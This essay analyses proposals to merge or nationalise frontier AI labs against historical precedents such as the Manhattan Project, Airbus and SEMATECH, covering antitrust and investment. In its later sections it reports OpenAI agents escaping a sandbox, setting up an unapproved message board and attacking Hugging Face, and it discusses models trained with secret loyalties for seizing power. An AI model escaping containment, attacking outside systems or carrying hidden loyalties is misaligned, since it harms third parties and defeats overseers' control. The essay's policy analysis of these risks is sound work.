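In 2020 the best-known plan for combining AI labs was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If another project with similar values and enough concern for safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Congress took a more modest step at the start of 2021, when it ordered a plan for computing power and data that American researchers could share. Two years later the task force in charge asked for $2.6 billion over six years. This would have helped universities keep up with the labs without changing the labs themselves.

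By 2023 some proposals went much further. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, suggested in the *Financial Times* that work on the most powerful systems should take place only in one highly secure facility, which he called the "Island". That November two leading labs briefly considered a merger, without any government's involvement. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and according to Reuters it asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether he would replace Altman and merge the companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

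### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought that no start-up could keep the weights of such a system from foreign spies, and that the government would not leave it in private hands. He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. He cited the atomic bomb as evidence that officials who ignore a new technology can change their minds very quickly, and the wartime agreement with Britain as a model for bringing in allies. The history fits his claim about speed better than his claim about security, because Soviet spies got the bomb's design from a government laboratory.

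Two months later, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would probably not take over the labs. They expected officials to add only as much control as national security seemed to require, for example through security rules and oversight of company decisions. The government already controls defence contractors in similar ways.

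In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI. The proposal looks more like the Apollo program, in that the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their equipment orders its highest priority rating. The recommendation did not require the companies to merge. The commission used the Manhattan Project as a precedent for urgency and scale. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing towards the same goal.

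Katzke soon argued against such a race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), he and Gideon Futerman reasoned that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as is usually assumed, China would have every reason to stop an American project, by force if necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned more specifically that a rival could see a huge complex of AI chips from space and sabotage it. Groves had little need to worry about this, because Germany and Japan had no practical means of attacking Oak Ridge. The objection is convincing against an openly announced crash programme in one place, but less so against a merger that left the data centres where they were.

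### Airbus and SEMATECH as models

Calls in 2025 for an "Airbus for AI" mostly concerned countries without a leading lab. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cited Airbus and CERN to argue that such countries could pool money and talent to depend less on the United States and China. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers and researchers together, but the companies would stay separate. The Commission's closest equivalent to a "CERN for AI", a scheme to share computing and data among scientists, started that November with about €107 million. Anthropic's commitments over the next few years come to almost a thousand times that amount per year, so the European scheme is too small to produce a competitor.

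People who want a "SEMATECH for AI" usually want only shared research. SEMATECH's members kept their best production methods to themselves, so an AI version would realistically cover safety testing and security rather than training. Part of this already exists in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Unlike SEMATECH, the Forum has no large common research budget.

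### Hadshar and Davidson's argument against merging

In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea of a single Western AI project. They argue that a merger would end competition between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project could still race each other, and that its effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. With a lead of a year, the United States could spend six months making a dangerous system safe and still be first, which it could not do with a lead of two months.

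Pooling chips should lengthen America's lead over China, but China might respond by merging its own labs, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off America's chips. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had sold it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause. The Manhattan Project gives this last worry some support, since work sped up after its leaders learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

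Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have more money for security and better access to the government's security methods. But spies would try harder and start earlier, perhaps before the defences were ready. Merging might therefore do more to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to persist. The government could also require strong protection at separate labs without merging them.

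Their main concern is concentrated power. A single project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several labs would. A small group could train the models to be secretly loyal to particular people, then use them to seize power. If there were several labs, outsiders with similar models would have a better chance of noticing this.

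Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose merging, partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks a race between labs will probably end in disaster could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project. They also admit that they would be wrong if regulation could not restrain Western labs. The evidence on this since 2024 is mixed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks of public appeals from the labs that autumn had produced no new laws. But Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to.

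Some people favour planning for a merger now because they think one is coming anyway. One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one lab. Hadshar and Davidson reply that this depends on revenue as well as cost. Suppose a training run costs $40 billion and the market is worth $100 billion after the cost of serving customers. Two labs that split the market would get $50 billion each, and both could pay for their training. If the market were worth only $60 billion, each would get $30 billion, so there would be room for only one. Sales are also growing quickly, so rising costs alone do not show that only one lab will be able to pay for training.

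Another argument is that the leading lab will use AI to improve its own AI so fast that nobody can catch up. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously, but think governments could limit the lead by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute to train. Selling weights would give spies more places to steal them from, a risk Hadshar and Davidson don't discuss at that point.

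### Designs for a safer single project

Hadshar and Davidson also sketch a single project with as few tasks as possible. It would do the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies. These companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. The opposite arrangement would keep labs separate but require a central body's approval before they trained a much more capable model.

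*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, suggests safeguards that would apply whether there is one AI project or several. Developers would train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and give more than one part of government access to the same capabilities. Will MacAskill and Hadshar proposed a multinational project in 2025 modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that began running international communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States started with 61% of Intelsat and gave up its majority as other members' shares grew. This is decent evidence that a leading country will share control to bring in allies. But a share in a telephone satellite gave nobody a military advantage over the United States, so the concession was much easier to make than it would be with AI.

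None of these designs fully prevents the project from ignoring its safeguards once it is powerful enough, a problem that Hadshar and Davidson raise themselves. A monopoly has no competitors to force it to offer reasonable terms, and its internal rules work only while someone enforces them, which overseers may not want to do. The congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, for example, mostly shared the agency's goals.

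### What governments had done by December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no government had ordered or paid for a merger of leading AI labs by early December 2026. The nearest case was Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha, but neither company makes the most capable models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mostly lists developments in chip exports, investigations and safety bills. It covers only the United States, and China might not announce such a merger.

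The Genesis Mission is, in name, the American programme closest to a combination of AI labs. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data and use AI to speed up scientific research. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. The next month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. The AI labs among them kept their models and went on competing.

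The government came closer to commanding a lab in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, or to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic's model was essential to national security and the other that the company was a danger to it. The Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

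The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because OpenAI and others were willing to supply it, and Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers. If the labs had been combined into a single project, the government would have had no other supplier and a stronger reason to force the project to comply.

In June 2026 Trump also said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake, while Anthropic had held no such talks. When *TIME* later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he said "I might." The model would be the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of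 Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. A small stake would give the government little control over a lab. But if the government owned part of several competitors, it would profit when they competed less, and might be slower to oppose a merger between them.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force with 120 days to write a report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not be a research laboratory. Its charter also covers how the government hears about AI incidents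 and responds to them under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report is due in early February 2027 and could still recommend a larger role.

These actions fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, although the date he forecast has not arrived. Some people outside the government support public ownership. In October 2026, Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that could not be left to oligarchs in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer had already argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he described such calls as a recurring reaction to new information technology.

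Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would halt work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules. That would stop the race between AI labs without changing who owns them. Neither bill has become law.

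### Cooperation and the antitrust problem

Labs can do some safety work together without merging or slowing down. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found, for example, that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. A merged lab could have run the same tests, but it would have had less reason to publish embarrassing results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from working together even when the benefits are clear.

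An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier. Amodei asked for one on 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and eventually other governments would join. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer might have to pass specified safety tests before going further. Labs might also limit compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Only the first step needs no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it alone.

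Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and plain agreements to produce less, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. A joint investment in safety research would carry less legal risk if each lab still set its own timetable.

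A pacing agreement might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would make a similar argument, and they would need to show that the agreement also helped competition in some way.

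A merger would at least partly avoid this difficulty, because one company can slow its own work without an agreement that section 1 would cover. But the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and a deal between two of the few leading labs would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call on the day he published it, and the first lawsuit soon followed. By 21 September, a plaintiff had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm their paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case shows why company lawyers worry that customers can sue even if the government promises not to.

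### Who wants an exemption?

Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). By October, however, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

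Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, suspected that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers against newcomers. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the large labs, made much the same complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* shows that officials from both parties doubted the need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products, and Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces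 the risks of AI.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. They have several possible routes:

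| Route | What labs would get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Register a research venture under the law Congress passed in 1984 | Rule-of-reason treatment, and only actual damages if they lose | Generally leaves out promises to restrict members' other research |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review letter | A statement of whether it intends to challenge a particular plan | Does not bind private plaintiffs |
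| Rely on new agency guidance, like a 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Reassurance about sharing technical threats | The 2014 statement does not settle questions of pace or release dates |
| Join a government-sponsored agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | Officials must sponsor and supervise it |
| Persuade Congress to pass an exemption | Protection in law, including from private suits | Could shield ordinary collusion and be hard to correct |

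The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The first three routes are probably enough for joint testing. Lawfare recommends that the agencies restore and update the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The same three routes are probably not enough for a pause. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned before Amodei's essay that antitrust law might prevent one. Critics who think guidance would be enough are mostly talking about sharing information.

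A law that slowed every lab would avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than each other. They may also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) took this approach. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one, and he thought the government might need the power to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

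David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies cannot. The objection is fair for rules that cover small models, but a rule could apply only above a high threshold of compute, as the one in the Casar bill would. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for safety rules on frontier models. Trump could veto such rules, and he has rejected calls to slow down.

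## Where the old cases fail as models for AI

Some critics think the old projects are poor guides to AI, whichever side cites them. In September 2026 Gibbons partly accepted the comparison with nuclear weapons, since in both fields one person's decision could harm millions. But voters elect an American president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* adds that the government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. These are good arguments for public control of AI, but not necessarily for a merger, because Gibbons wants rules that apply to every company. Other differences bear more directly on whether a merger would work.

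### Weights are easier to copy than bombs

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had it, including South Africa, which gave it up. The Soviet Union had stolen designs but still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a frontier lab's model weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

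Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and tampering with hardware. They thought no lab could yet protect its weights against the most capable states.

A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing anything. In distillation, it sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The accusers are commercial rivals of the accused, so their claims need independent checking. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they would share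 information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Merging might help a little more, because one security team could see suspicious customers who now spread their questions across several labs. But it could not stop distillation as long as the merged lab sold access to its models.

Many Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. The change of method may explain some of the difference, and both estimates leave out unreleased models. Gibbons mentions two recent cases of labs restricting or delaying their strongest models, so open models are probably further behind the labs' best private models than these estimates suggest. Still, a merged project could quickly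 lose a lead of a few months, even if nobody stole from it.

The usual reply is that compute is physical. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), a former nuclear officer concedes that AI "has no plutonium", but argues that governments can control advanced chips and large training clusters. Vermeer similarly thinks that nuclear-style governance could suit AI if dangerous systems needed large resources and equipment that inspectors could monitor. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that one very large national training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. A data centre of that size would be hard to hide, and soldiers could guard it. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* discusses putting data centres on Army bases.

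This reply is convincing about training, but less so about controlling the trained model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so guarding the largest data centre would do little once someone had taken a copy of the weights. Ideas would also be hard to contain, because a researcher who quits an AI lab can raise money and rent chips, whereas a physicist who quit Los Alamos could not build another Hanford. The Manhattan Project's near-monopoly on bomb materials is therefore a weak reason to expect that a single project could keep AI to itself.

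### More private money than any state project had

Several of the old cases, including Airbus and ICL, depended on state money, whereas the leading AI companies have so far relied mostly on private money.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that investment in AI and data centres will equal about 2% of American output.

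| Programme | Cost in recent dollars | Share of US output | Time the four companies would need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $34 billion in total | 0.4% in the peak year | About 15 days |
| Apollo | About $309 billion in total | 0.4% in the peak year, or 0.8% for all of NASA | About four and a half months |
| AI and data centres, 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion for four companies | About 2% | One year |

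The last column assumes the companies' average daily spending in the third quarter, about $2.3 billion.

The comparison exaggerates how much goes into developing AI. Most data centres serve customers for at least part of the time, and some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter. No single lab can use all the chips, either. But these corrections are too small to reverse the conclusion. In 2025 Epoch AI imagined a national project that would spend $244 billion a year, the same share of US output as NASA at its peak. A year later, four companies were spending three times as much.

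A government could still pool compute. Epoch AI estimated that bringing American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, even without new money. A government could also wait longer than investors for a return. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that the same four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in one quarter than their operations brought in. In November, 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one large AI spender to announce a cut within six months. If investors pulled out, a state might have to decide whether to fund the labs through a slump, as European governments did for Airbus in the 1970s.

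But a rescue would cost much more than that one. By the end of September, Google alone had promised to make $924 billion of future purchases. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that forecasters expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 3% of American output a year from 2027 to 2029, well over twice the peak of the telecoms boom that ended in a crash in 2000.

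The amount of private money in AI also makes its development harder to stop. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that the main difference between AI and the bomb is economic, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Groves had to worry about what Congress would say if he failed, but the head of a merged AI lab would also have to worry about pension funds and lenders. This is a reason to doubt that removing Western competitors would be enough to let the lab slow down.

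### A billion users and no dominant buyer

No customer is as important to the AI labs as the Pentagon is to Lockheed Martin. In May 2025 Meta said that a billion people a month were using its AI assistant, many of them inside apps such as WhatsApp. That October OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The two groups overlap and most users don't pay, but some do, and so do businesses.

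Carril and Duggan thought that weapons costs did not clearly rise after the 1990s mergers because the government was such a powerful buyer. Without such a buyer, a simple model predicts that a merger would raise prices. Suppose the price of a product is 7 − Q, where Q is the total amount sold, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms competing on quantity would each sell 2 units, at a price of 3. If they merged, the new firm would earn the most by selling 3 units at a price of 4, so customers would get one unit fewer and pay a third more for each.

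Many AI customers could switch to an open model that is a few months behind, so a merged Western lab could charge much more only for work that needed the very best model. A government could also regulate the price, as governments do for some water and power companies. But both of these limits on price depend on competitors or regulators, whereas the Pentagon may have been protected by its own buying power. The defence mergers are therefore poor evidence that merging AI labs would not raise prices.

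The number of users also makes secrecy expensive. Gibbons contrasts AI with the Pentagon's idea of "surety" for nuclear weapons, which means keeping them safe, secure and under control. An AI company earns money by letting as many people as possible use its product. A project that kept its models to itself would give up that income, a loss the Manhattan Project didn't face.

One way to avoid this would be to copy Apollo instead. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that advanced AI will be useful in many fields, so a country will gain more from spreading it than from restricting it. They also fear that a secret military programme would make people distrust AI, as fear of nuclear weapons and radiation made them distrust nuclear power. Their proposal would fund research that companies neglect, teach people to use AI and build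 more power stations. It would suit a business with a billion users much better than a secret project would. But they expect it to bring wide benefits as Apollo did, and Kantor and Whalley found little sign of such benefits in the manufacturing data. The proposal also differs from Apollo in that its main aim would be to spread a technology.

### No agreed finish line

AI development has no milestone as easy to recognize as the explosion of the first atomic bomb or the first Moon landing. The stated goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought. A model can be far better than most people at one kind of task and fail at another that looks easier, so researchers can disagree for years about whether they have reached AGI.

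Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that AGI was "a Manhattan Project away", meaning that the main theoretical problems were solved and a huge amount of money could finish the job within a few years. They argue that whether money helps depends on how easily many people can work on separate parts of the problem at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to build. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into enriching uranium, making plutonium and designing the bomb.

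In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely still approaching the runway. They also allowed that it might already be there, if making existing models larger was enough, or that there might never be a runway, because one sudden discovery would complete the work. The field has since changed a good deal on most of the six signs they suggested watching.

| Sign | What it would look like | The position in 2026 |
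|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems | Solving each one would add up to AGI | No agreed list |
| A known return on resources | Researchers can predict what more compute and data will achieve | Partly: predictions of average performance are better than predictions of new abilities |
| Progress that money can buy | Equipment matters more than rare insights | Much stronger than in 2020 |
| Parallel routes | Several approaches could get past an obstacle | Mixed: many labs, but most rely on similar designs |
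| Fast feedback | Researchers quickly learn whether an idea works | Fast for computer code, slow for the largest training runs |
| Behaviour of well-informed organisations | Labs seek and governments provide far more money | Clear for companies, less clear for governments |

By these signs, AI is much closer to the runway than it was. Levin and Maas pointed out in 2020 that no lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it, and took this as evidence that the companies did not think AGI was close. By the same reasoning, today's spending suggests that they now think large investments will pay off. But an investor can profit from a good coding assistant even if AGI never arrives, so the spending is weaker evidence about AGI than Levin and Maas would have expected. Companies can also be wrong, as the American military was when it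 spent about $100 million a year on an advanced AI programme from 1983 to 1993, long before the science was ready.

Levin and Maas expected a final sprint to cost something like $80 billion a year, and wrongly thought this would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Amazon spent almost that much in one quarter of 2026, although not all of it went to AI and the comparison doesn't adjust for inflation. If a sprint has started, private companies started it without a state bringing them together.

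AI development has no clear end point, which makes it harder to use the Manhattan Project and Apollo as proof that a large organisation with one target can hit it. A single AI project would also have no obvious point at which to close, and both NASA and the weapons laboratories found new work after finishing their first task. The project could set itself narrower goals, such as protecting weights against the best foreign spies or finding a reliable way to test a model for dangerous behaviour. Engineers would know roughly when they had met these goals, but a joint research body could also pursue them without any labs merging.

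### Slow mergers and fast models

Past mergers were slow to deliver their benefits. Defence contractors took an average of 21 months to pass savings into their rates, and ICL took more than six years to bring out its new range. Even Google, which already owned both of its AI groups, was still moving teams a year after combining them.

The effect of such delays in AI is fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI takes growth of about four times a year as the trend for the compute in the largest training runs. If pooling multiplies the largest project's compute by *m*, the head start it gains over that trend is:

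months gained = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(4)

Epoch AI's figure of four to five times gives 12 to 14 months. A merger that delayed the labs' work by more than about a year would therefore cancel its advantage in compute.

The labs could reduce the loss by continuing to train separately while lawyers and managers arranged the merger. A government could also act much faster in a crisis than companies do in peacetime. CSIS points out that Groves put up whole cities in under two years. Construction may not be the slowest part now, since Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, according to Epoch AI. Getting two research groups to use the same methods and accept the same managers would probably take longer. Very large training runs also need a series of smaller trials first, which extra money cannot shorten much.

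Even for people who want a merger mainly for safety, a delay helps only if the time goes into making models safer, and researchers arguing about software and job titles are not doing that. The delay would also give competitors outside the merger time to catch up.

Airbus and SEMATECH look less encouraging as models for AI labs because both had time to recover from a poor start. Airbus had sold hardly any aircraft six years after its founding, but it still succeeded. SEMATECH spent its first years on a plan its members did not really want, then found a better one. They had this time because a new aircraft or chip-making machine stays useful for years. An AI lab that took as long to recover could fall several generations of models behind.

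### AI researchers that break out of tests

Much of the argument for bringing experts together depends on experts being scarce. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission hesitated to open a second weapons laboratory partly because it would compete with Los Alamos for scientists. AI labs also compete fiercely for researchers, but their own models now do a large part of the work. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work, and the figure has probably risen since.

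This makes pooled compute more valuable, because a project with four times the chips could run about four times as many AI researchers. It also makes losing staff after a merger less damaging than it was at ICL. But if a few managers could run a frontier lab with the help of its models, fewer people would be able to object to what the lab was doing. A single project would give those managers even more power.

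AI labs also have a security problem that Groves never had: he had to stop people from taking secrets out of Los Alamos, but they must also stop their models from escaping. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unapproved message board, found a weakness that let them out, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that advanced AI looks much harder to control than nuclear weapons.

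Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language account of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, mentions reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. It adds that these incidents have not yet done large-scale harm, so they may not create enough political pressure for lasting oversight.

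Whether one project would reduce this risk depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose four labs each had a 5% chance of a serious escape in a year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

A single project would be safer by this measure if its chance of an escape was below 19%. It might well manage that if it had the best security staff from all four labs and no Western competitor to hurry it. But it would probably run as many agents as the four labs had run together, so it would have more opportunities for an escape than any one lab had, and one flaw in its sandbox would affect all its work at once.

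The damage from each escape could also be greater. The project's agents would have more chips and probably better models, and they might be connected to government systems. Outsiders with much weaker models might struggle to notice an attack or defend themselves. A merger could therefore make escapes rarer but worse, and nobody has good enough data to say which effect would be larger.

None of the old cases involved a product that might work around its own safeguards, so they can't settle what would happen if AI labs merged. The closest lesson is from Oak Ridge, where the staff storing enriched uranium had not been told that too much of it in one place was dangerous. An AI project that hid the details of its own accidents from its engineers could repeat that mistake.

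### Haste and secrecy

These differences are mostly about the technology and the business around it, so they weaken the bomb project less as a guide to how people behave when they think they are in a race. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to study why scientists kept working on something they knew was so dangerous. He found their reasons very similar to those AI developers give today, and he expects superintelligence to be built if it is possible. One case can't support a prediction that strong, but the similarity is worth taking seriously.

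The clearest warning from these cases is that people can overestimate their rivals. Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* records that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that secrecy probably sped up the postwar arms race, because advocates of an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb could point to exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

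American AI labs know more about their main foreign rivals than Groves knew about Germany. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can download one and measure how good it is. These tests show the minimum that China can do and make wild guesses less likely, though they do not reveal what the companies or the Chinese government keep private. If a secret American project led China to merge its own labs and stop publishing, both countries would lose much of this information about each other.

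Secrecy can also keep people who leave a project from explaining why. Joseph Rotblat had to keep his reason for leaving Los Alamos from his colleagues. Gibbons notes that AI researchers have resigned publicly to warn about the risks of their work. In a classified project they could still resign, but might not be allowed to say what had worried them.
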